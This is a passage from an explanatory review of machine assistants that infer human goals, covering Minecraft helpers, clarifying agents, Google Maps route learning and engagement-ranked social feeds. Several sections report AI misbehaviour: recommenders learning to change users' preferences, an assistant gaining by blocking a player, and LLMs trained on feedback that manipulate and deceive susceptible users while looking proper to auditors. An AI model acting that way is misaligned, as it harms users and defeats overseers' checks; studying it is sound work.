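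Laidlaw and colleagues improved the assistant slightly by removing the network's memory of earlier moves, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for choosing the right kind of block. The assistant then built 7% of the house. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it can then gain by preventing the player from placing blocks.

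### Predicting the house, then planning

Their replacement, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero needs to know what each move leads to and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither, because the next position depends on the player and the score depends on the hidden house. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to fill both gaps. From the history of the game so far, the network produces four outputs:

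- the probability of each kind of block in each cell of the finished house
- the probability of each action the player might take next
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- a suggestion of what the assistant should do

The first output replaces the impossible list of houses with 11,000 probabilities, ten for each cell. The assistant then plans its move with a tree search, which repeats these steps:

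1. From the current position, it picks an action for itself. It favours actions that have done well in the search so far, and actions that the network suggests but the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the player at random, using the network's predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new position and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
4. It continues from there until it reaches a position it hasn't considered before, where the network estimates the remaining reward.
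5. It uses the total to update the average value of every action along the way.

After 100 repetitions in training, or 20 in testing, the assistant chooses among its actions, favouring those it tried most often.

Suppose the player has placed three stone blocks in a row, and the network gives a probability of 0.8 that the next cell is also stone and 0.2 that it is empty. Placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If the network gives a probability of only 0.3 that a window belongs in a cell, placing one is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the assistant should leave the cell alone. The network also updates its predictions of the house after each imagined move by the player, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting.

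The training games are simulated, so the true house is known and the network can learn to predict it directly, whereas PPO learns mainly from the score. Laidlaw and colleagues first tested both methods on houses that the assistants had not seen in training, with a simulated player that imitated recordings of real players.

| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Simulated player's building actions | Share of the house finished |
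|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 71% |
| PPO | 0% | 203 | 72% |
| PPO with the changes | 7% | 191 | 74% |
| AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 | 80% |

Switching off the search after training did not change the last row, so the search helped only during training, by giving the network better moves to copy. A version of AssistanceZero without memory made no useful contribution to the house.

### Choosing a simulated player

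In that test, the assistant practised with the same simulated player that it later helped, so its model of the player's behaviour was exactly right. Real players will differ from any simulation, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight behavioural models to find out which came closest to real play. They recorded 18 games by five people, who built alone in half the games and with an experienced player's help in the other half.

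Two of the models maximise reward, one using PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other using AlphaZero. Three models imitate the recordings, and three combine imitation with planning by a method called piKL. In each group of three, one model was trained on the games played alone, one on the games with help, and one on both. All eight models have access to the target house, as a real player does. The table compares the two reward-maximising models, the imitation and piKL models trained on both sets of games, and the real players. The log loss is for players building alone.

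| Behavioural model | Log loss on real players' actions | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

The imitation model typically gave the player's actual move a probability of about 15%, while the PPO model gave it about 5 in a million. The PPO model built more than twice as fast as people do, but the imitation model built too slowly. The imitation model's small errors probably add up, because one odd move leads to a position unlike any in the recordings, where its next prediction is worse.

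piKL runs a tree search that starts from the imitation model's probabilities, so it finds moves that are both rewarding and typical of people. It predicts single actions almost as well as imitation alone and builds at about the speed of real players. That speed is partly a result of tuning. One setting controls the balance between reward and imitation, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose a value that matched the players. With a lower value the simulated player finished 60% of the house in five minutes, and with a higher one 36%.

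They also found that people's actions depend on more than the current situation. Removing the imitation model's memory of earlier moves raised its log loss from 1.89 to 2.13. They suggest that memory lets one model represent players of different skill, since a player's early moves show how good they are.

They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL players helped most, and those trained with reward-maximising players helped least. The comparison shows how much a misspecified model of the player can reduce an assistant's help, although all the people in it were simulated. The best model also needed recordings of people pursuing known goals and the true reward function to plan with, and a machine in someone's home would have neither.

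### Sixteen players

For the trial with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant that had practised with the simulated piKL player trained on all the recordings. With that player, it built 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Two other assistants saved only four or five actions. One, similar to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, predicted what a player would do without knowing the goal, and acted only when it was confident. The other was the same network with further training on recordings of the experienced helper.

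Sixteen people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with the assistant that imitated the helper, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with a human expert. The order of the conditions varied between participants to spread out the effect of practice, and the researchers did not tell participants which assistant they had. Participants rated helpfulness out of 5.

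| Helper | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

With AssistanceZero, participants needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. It had used the broken block as evidence about the house the player wanted and updated its prediction, which nobody had programmed it to do.

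The results show that a machine can help real people with a goal it was never told, even when there are too many possible goals to list. They are weaker evidence that it could help with goals people choose themselves. Each assistant helped one person, whose goal was complete, fixed and displayed on the screen, so no participant could be unsure of it or change their mind. The training and test houses came from the same collection, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not report whether the assistant could help someone build something else, such as a bridge.

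The comparison with imitation was also uneven. The imitator's examples of helping came from only nine games, while AssistanceZero trained in simulation for hundreds of rounds. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they did not test, partly because it is hard to judge whether a single move, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

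### Goals expressed in words

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested applying the approach to chatbots, with messages as the actions and a language model playing the user. AssistanceZero can't be transferred directly, because a goal expressed in ordinary language has no grid of cells to fill with probabilities. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, which instead has a language model propose a few hypotheses about what the user wants and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's possible replies to decide whether to ask a question or act.

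Suppose someone asks for an omelette, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that they are happy with milk in it. The right omelette scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and trouble. Cooking with milk without asking has an expected score of 0.7 and asking first scores 0.9, so the assistant should ask. Now suppose the user can send the wrong omelette back and get the right one, which also subtracts 0.1. Cooking without asking then has an expected score of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the assistant should start cooking.

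Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested methods on ambiguous questions, both with users who could correct an answer and with users who could not. When corrections were possible, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. In a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically for the task, which asked about five times as many questions. They also found that commercial models set to reason for longer asked fewer clarifying questions.

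Language models played all the users in these tests. The assistant's internal model of the user was deliberately different from the simulated user in the test, which made the test harder than AssistanceZero's first one. Human checkers agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Still, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step.

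People also change their goals as they talk. Someone may ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, then remember that a guest can't eat dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to people whose set of goals can grow, shrink and change. The system keeps a list of candidate sets in plain language, and a language model compares them in pairs to find the most likely one.

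A separate test of the pairwise ranking method used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates always included the right answer, the method picked it every time, compared with 59–63% for asking the model which candidate was most likely. When the system had to propose the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for every other method. For open-ended goals, generating the right hypothesis may therefore be harder than picking it from a list.

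In simulated shopping, housework and coding, at least one version of Ma and colleagues' system did as well as or better than assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it, though it cost somewhat more to run. Language models played the users and scored the results, but human raters in a small check ranked the methods in broadly the same order. Ma and colleagues also report that a judge could trace each of their system's actions to a goal much more easily, but their scoring penalised systems that did not display any goals.

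Letting goals change also creates a risk. The reward in this game is the number of current goals satisfied, so a machine could raise the reward by talking the user into goals that are easy to satisfy. This can't happen when the goal is fixed, as it is when the user is building a house in Minecraft.

### Questions for people who can see the answer

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) returned to real participants in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. Each participant saw a photograph that the assistant could not see, and the assistant had to get an image generator to reproduce it. The participant wrote a request, then answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, one at a time, up to 15. The assistant then wrote a full description for the generator.

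The assistant had learned to ask questions by practising with simulated users. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewarded the assistant for the share of hidden details in its final description. When it asked one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. Without asking questions, the trained and untrained versions both recovered about 14% of the hidden details, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

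In the trial, 76 people completed 456 rounds, half with the trained assistant and half with the untrained one. The table gives averages per round. Improvement is how much more similar the final image was to the photograph than an image made from the participant's first request, on a scale where identical images score 1.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
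| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words exchanged in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Improvement in similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got better images from fewer questions, though they read and wrote more. Both improvements in similarity are small, and similarity scores do not measure user satisfaction.

The trial also exposed an error in the model of the user. M R and colleagues had trained another version with simulated users who lost patience at random, but it did no better with impatient simulated users than the version trained with patient ones. Real participants stopped sooner with the better assistant. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and their model of impatience didn't include this. They also note that the photograph gave everyone a stable target. Someone planning a birthday card may have nothing to look at, and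 may work out what they want by answering the questions.

### Helping without guessing

An assistant can also help without guessing the goal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to increase the programmer's empowerment, meaning how much the programmer's actions affect what happens next. A programmer typing a routine line has little influence because the rest of the line is predictable, so the assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

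In training, a language model reads existing code and estimates how predictable each continuation is. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.92, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.37, so the assistant suggests only the first three.

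Eighteen people tried this assistant on programming problems, along with an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which version was in use. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the trained version. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the untrained one, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The trained version made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one.

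Ellis and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one that infers goals, so the trial doesn't show which approach is better. The Copilot-like assistant in Minecraft worked on a similar principle, acting only when it was confident of the player's next move, and it built just 2% of the house. Predictable work may be a larger part of programming than of designing a house. The approach has an advantage when the goal is hard to infer, since an assistant that never guesses the goal can't become confident in a wrong guess. But it can't do the parts of a task that require knowing the goal.

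### Robots and the wrong kind of help

The few trials with robots are small. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people shared control of a robot arm that had no preset list of the tasks they might want to do. The robot kept several guesses about the goal and updated them as the person steered. On tasks it initially lacked suitable skills for, its help improved with repetition.

A robot can also act in ways that reveal the person's goal sooner. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes a method for tasks in which the same early steps can lead to several goals, as in Lazarski and Fisac's example, where a block at the side fits both the squat shape and the tall one. The robot looks for critical decision points to identify the person's goal quickly while they work together.

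All these trials count success as reaching the goal with less work from the person, which is the wrong measure for someone who wants to learn how to do the work. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, studied people learning to race drones in a simulator. They treated coaching as a game in which the learner wants to fly well now, with help, while the coach earns reward for how well the learner would fly alone.

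Here everyone knows the goal, but the learner's skill is hidden. The coach infers it from how the learner flies, treating them as Boltzmann-rational with a rationality parameter, beta, that rises with skill. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from their mistakes, but when the goal is given, the mistakes can be measured against it.

The coach blends the learner's commands with those of an expert program. For example, if the learner tilts the drone by 20 degrees, the expert would tilt it by 40, and the expert's weight is 0.25, the drone tilts by 25 degrees. In training, the coach learned when to lower this weight and let the learner fail. In a trial with 33 people, 40 minutes of its coaching cut average lap times by 27.9%, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other AI coaches.

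## Deployed systems that learn from what users do

Unlike the experimenters in the trials of assistants, companies whose products learn from their users have records of what millions of people did but not of what they wanted. Google Maps learns route preferences from people's driving, and the main obstacle was the amount of computation. Social media feeds learn from clicks and viewing time, which takes less computation, but a click may be poor evidence of what someone wants.

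### Why inferring rewards is expensive

To test how well a candidate reward function explains someone's behaviour, a learner must work out what a person with that reward function would do, which means solving the whole decision process. It then adjusts the rewards slightly and solves the process again. Rawat and Rust count the steps for the simplest method, which solves the Bellman equation by recalculating every state's value in rounds. The steps per round are proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, because any action in any state might lead to any other state. The kitchen with three levels of coffee and three actions needs 3 × 3² = 27 steps a round.

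The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the kitchen holds twelve supplies, each at one of three levels, it has 3¹² = 531,441 states, and a round takes about 850 billion steps. Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. In 1989, Chow and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can always avoid it when the variables are continuous. Some problems have a structure that makes them easier, and approximation can help with others. AssistanceZero, for example, avoided a similar problem by predicting each cell of the house separately.

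### Two hundred million road segments

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the world's roads. Each state is one of about 200 million road segments, and each action is a turn onto another segment. Rewards are zero or negative, so the driver tries to reach the destination with the smallest total penalty. The decision process differs slightly for each destination. The learner trained on 110 million trips that people made while using the app's navigation.

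Roads have a helpful structure, because a driver usually has only a few exits to choose from. The team also kept the number of variables down by using fixed travel times, predicted from past traffic. Adding the hour of the day to the state would have multiplied the 200 million states by 24. Even without it, the data for the whole network did not fit in a graphics processor's fast memory, so the team made four changes:

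- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward function for each.
- They simplified the map. A driver on a segment with only one exit has no choice to make, so they merged it with the next segment. They also split junctions with many exits into several with fewer. Together these steps made training 2.7 times faster and hardly affected accuracy.
- They gave the calculation a better starting point. A standard route-finding algorithm quickly computes the reward of the best route from each segment to the destination, and the learner starts from those values. This saved 16% of the training time.
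- They limited the most expensive kind of planning to the first few steps of a route.

The last change also alters the behavioural model. Barnes and colleagues assume that a driver may choose at random for the first H steps, then follows the best route from there. At H = 1 their method is Boltzmann rationality, and with no limit on H it is maximum causal entropy. They got the most accurate routes at H = 10, where training was also faster than with maximum causal entropy, though their 70% figure could mean either 70% less time or 70% greater speed. They suggest that people consider many alternatives nearby and make rough guesses about the rest, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people look only a limited distance ahead.

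Maximum causal entropy can also break down on a road map, because it gives some probability to every route, including those that loop. Suppose every junction has two exits and every segment has a reward of −1. Each extra step doubles the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each by e⁻¹, about 0.37. The total weight is therefore multiplied by 2 × 0.37 = 0.74 per step, and the calculation converges. With a reward of −0.5 per segment, the factor is 2 × 0.61 = 1.21, so the longest routes dominate and the simulated driver never arrives. Barnes and colleagues prove that training breaks down when the equivalent factor for the whole network exceeds 1. A finite H avoids the problem.

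Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 1.4 years. The team compared several kinds of reward function in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. The table shows how often the suggested route exactly matched the one the person took. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the worldwide version of each reward function.

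| Reward function | Parameters | Driving | Mopeds and other two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | – | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned, simple weighted sum | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned, neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned, one number for each segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned, neural network plus one number for each segment | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

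The choice of behavioural model mattered much less than the size of the reward function. With the largest reward function, Boltzmann rationality matched 49.9% of driving trips, maximum causal entropy 50.1% and the mixture of the two 50.3%.

### What counts as a better route

The 16 to 24% improvement in routes that Google reported refers to these exact matches. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% is for two-wheelers in the smaller test areas, because Google had no worldwide data for them. Exact matching is strict, since one different turn counts as a failure. The share of segments that the suggested and actual routes had in common, a more forgiving measure, rose only from 69% to 72% for driving worldwide.

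Both measures test how well the learner predicts what drivers did. The test trips came from the same two weeks as the training trips, on different dates, so they show that the learner can predict more of the same behaviour. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel choices, that the platform had selected the routes in this study, so the trips may not reveal what people prefer. If a driver follows the app's directions without thinking, the trip shows what the app recommended. A learner that treats the trip as a free choice is then partly learning the earlier system's recommendations.

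This objection has limits, because many drivers must have been making some choices of their own. Barnes and colleagues considered training a model to pick the best of the five or so routes that Google Maps already offers, but rejected the idea partly because the route a person took was often not among them. Filtering the data may have caused a different bias. The team removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, which removes errors but may also exclude people who took a longer route because they enjoyed it.

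The parameters for single segments also mix preferences with mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map data treated one road as private property because it had a gate, and the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, since the gate is almost never closed, and the learner gave that segment a large positive adjustment. The adjustment gave them a better route, but it corrected a map error and didn't reflect a preference. In Syracuse, the learner adjusted the reward of a segment that is only sometimes closed. An adjustment based on average use can't show when the segment is closed. Tran and colleagues recommend removing impossible actions from the model, because a penalty, however large, still leaves them available.

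One of the problems in the proofs does not arise on this road network. In the kitchen, potential shaping could lead a machine to recommend walking to a closed shop. Here, rewards are not discounted and each turn always leads to the same place, so potential shaping adds the same total to every route between two points. It therefore can't change which route is best, even if the destination changes or a road closes. Google can calculate the reward of every segment once, store the results and search for the best route to any destination. A policy that copied drivers would need separate entries for each destination.

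*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) mentions live experiments that gave users either the new or the old routes, the comparison needed to find out whether drivers prefer the new ones. It reports "intuitive wins" but gives no figures.

Researchers do not appear to have published anything larger since. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still called it the largest published real-world application. Tran and colleagues, who searched the literature up to mid-August, describe no other travel study on this scale.

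### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies rank posts by predicting how users will react. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. This method treats a reaction as a sign that the user wants to see the post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption by asking people about the tweets Twitter had picked for them.

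The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that the person couldn't read them yet. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological tweets control for whom people choose to follow, so a difference between the sets comes from the ranking.

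The table shows the algorithm's effect compared with chronological order. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of the engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
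| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, which suggests that they want it. But when asked about individual tweets, users only slightly preferred the ones it chose, and for political tweets they preferred those from the chronological feed. The algorithm therefore predicts engagement well without giving people much more of what they say they want.

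The study measured only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Answering questions about 20 tweets also differs from scrolling past them. The algorithm partly influenced even the chronological tweets, since people tend to follow accounts it has already shown them.

### Impulse and considered choice

Someone at a party can eat most of a bowl of crisps while hoping that the host will take the bowl away, and a host who judges by the crisps eaten will refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to build a model of a feed. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from how it interprets their behaviour.

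In the model, a user has a considered side, which decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive side, which acts first once the user is scrolling. While the considered side is interested, each item is worth v to it, and its interest continues after each item with probability q. The time spent on each item would be worth W if the user did something else. Each item appeals to the impulsive side with probability p, and when it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

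A visit has two phases. In the first, the considered side is still interested, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, it has had enough but impulse carries the user on, for another p/(1 − p) items. The averages for the whole visit are

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform sees the first quantity but not the second. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

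| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Appeals more to impulse | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Appeals even more to impulse | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third feeds have the same average visit length, but one gives the user nine times as much value as the other. A platform that tests each against the original will record the same success for both. If it keeps raising p, engagement grows until the net value to the user reaches zero. Beyond that point the user, on reflection, stops opening the app, and the average falls from ten items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit.

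Content that appeals to impulse can also be worth more to the user's considered side, so engagement isn't always misleading. Suppose that v = 2 + 2p and q stays at 0.8. As p increases, the net value rises to a peak of about 9.7 when p is 0.68 and the user views about 7 items. To maximise engagement, the platform would keep raising p to about 0.93, when the user views about 19 items and gains nothing.

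A user's decision to open the app is better evidence of their preferences than the time they spend on it, because the considered side makes that decision. But it shows only whether the net value is above zero, so it cannot distinguish between the two nine-item feeds in the table, both of which users would open. The model makes another normative assumption, that the considered side's preferences are the real ones, but someone who enjoys an idle evening of videos might reject it. As with the café-goer's habit, behaviour alone cannot show whether the assumption is right.

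### Ranking by what people say they want

A system could instead ask users what they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by building each participant's feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of about 20 they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because they had fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level, so asking people what they want may produce a one-sided feed.

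The researchers had only a small pool of tweets, and Twitter had chosen half of them for engagement, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The result also depended on how they broke ties. When a reader wanted several tweets equally and the researchers favoured the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. That rule adds the researchers' own judgement about what a good feed contains.

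Agan and colleagues had earlier found the reverse for race and religion on Facebook, where engagement ranking favoured people's own group and ranking by stated preference reduced the effect. Milli and colleagues conclude that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. If so, a platform can't separate impulse from considered choice by assuming that every bias is impulsive.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds. These feeds resembled a feed designed to maximise engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' feeds were no more closed to opposing political views, which is evidence against the concern that stated preferences create echo chambers. However, the participants had said they wanted politically diverse news, and their selections did not contain noticeably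 more of it. What people say they want in general may differ from what they pick item by item, even when they choose deliberately.

How researchers ask people about their preferences also affects the results. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds built from an interview about what the user wanted with a baseline that didn't use their answers. Participants preferred the interview feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. People who instead set their preferences through a structured manual process split almost evenly, with 33% preferring their own feed and 28% the baseline. An interview may help people express wishes that they wouldn't think to enter in a form.

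Some researchers rank feeds by broad values instead of opinions about single posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people compared two rankings of posts from their own feeds and picked the one that better reflected a value they held. This tests whether a ranking expresses the value, but someone who cares about tradition may still not want a feed full of posts that express it.

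### When the system changes the user

Feeds may change users' preferences while learning them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this for political views in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), a field experiment run on X in 2023. They randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their party identification did not detectably change.

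Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that users kept following accounts they had started following under the algorithm. This may be why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. It is also a problem for a system learning the user's preferences, because a list of followed accounts looks like a record of the user's own choices, although the algorithm helped to produce it.

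A feed can also change its users' attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers changed how often people saw posts hostile to political opponents. Showing fewer of these posts for one week reduced dislike of the other side by about as much as that dislike had grown in three years. The experiment did not establish how long the effect lasts.

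Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why a system might learn to change its users without anyone intending it. They extend the Markov decision process so that its state includes the user's state of mind, which determines the reward function. The system's actions can change the user's state of mind.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and rates every later one +100. His ratings total −100 after one recommendation, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans more than two steps ahead, will therefore always turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Recommenders that maximise total clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects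 the user's state of mind at that moment. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for settings with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average ratings after it are higher than any system could earn without it.

Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but creates others. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will show it, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is safe in every setting.

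They then compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead. The objectives differ in which version of the person judges the outcome.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system makes people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| The person at the start | The system holds people to views they might have outgrown |
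| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help people improve on that, and may still influence them |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on their preferences allowed | Often the system can only do nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | The system may choose clickbait, and can't carry out long plans |
| One version that the designer considers right | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
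| Every version the person could become, all of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Often only doing nothing passes |

A system that optimises for the person's starting preferences gains nothing simply by changing them, but it can still serve the person badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system with the same objective will keep him one.

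The mathematics can't determine which changes are acceptable. If the content in Bob's example were piano lessons, which a pupil hates at first and later loves, the numbers could be identical, but many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system already knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. This strengthens their conclusion in one way, since the difficulty remains even when the system has nothing left to infer. But the examples don't show how often real systems behave like this.

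In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them, and behaved properly with everyone else. Someone checking 20 random conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

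Real users' preferences can also shift after contact with an AI that nobody trained to shift them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Participants rated the chatbot above a human listener only if they had preferred it beforehand, but talking to it made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to a chatbot daily, and their preferences moved towards AI and away from people only when the conversations were personal.

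A learner that counted their later choices would infer that these people prefer chatbots, but not that the earlier conversations had contributed to the preference. The preference could still be real, since some participants may have found the chatbot better than they expected. Carroll and colleagues' model doesn't distinguish a change in what people want from a change in what they believe, because it treats both as part of the person's state of mind.

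Some preferences are more stable, at least by people's own account. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Seeing their old answers first may have influenced them, though, and agreeing took less effort than writing a new answer.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. Designers would estimate how the person's preferences would develop under the system and under a baseline policy, then measure the distance between the two. People could still change their minds, because the limit would apply only to the change that the system causes. The limit depends on the baseline, which the paper says should reflect the person's culture and stage of development. For someone who has used an algorithmic feed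 for ten years, a chronological feed would be a doubtful baseline, because the algorithm led them to follow some of the accounts in it.

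## Many people with conflicting preferences

Google Maps fits a reward function to the trips of millions of drivers, and chatbot developers usually fit one to the choices of many raters. If those people want different things, fitting a single reward function also determines whose preferences count, even if no one chose a rule for deciding this.

### Rewards without a common scale

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. The other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Everyone always picks the answer they value more. If a learner pools their choices, A wins 60% of the time and ranks first. But the average value of A is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while the average value of B is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

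Watching for longer doesn't help, because behaviour fixes each person's rewards only up to scale, as the identifiability proofs showed. The second group would choose exactly the same way if they valued B at 0.1. To add up rewards across people, the learner needs an assumption about how one person's units convert into another's. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison.

Mistakes can supply some of the missing information. If everyone is Boltzmann-rational with beta at 1, the first group picks A only 73% of the time, because its members care little, and the second group almost never picks it. A's share of all choices drops to 44%, so the learner correctly ranks B first. This works only if beta is the same for everyone, because the learner can't distinguish a person who chooses carelessly from one who hardly cares. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that even methods designed for diverse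 preferences generally assume that people express them equally strongly or reliably.

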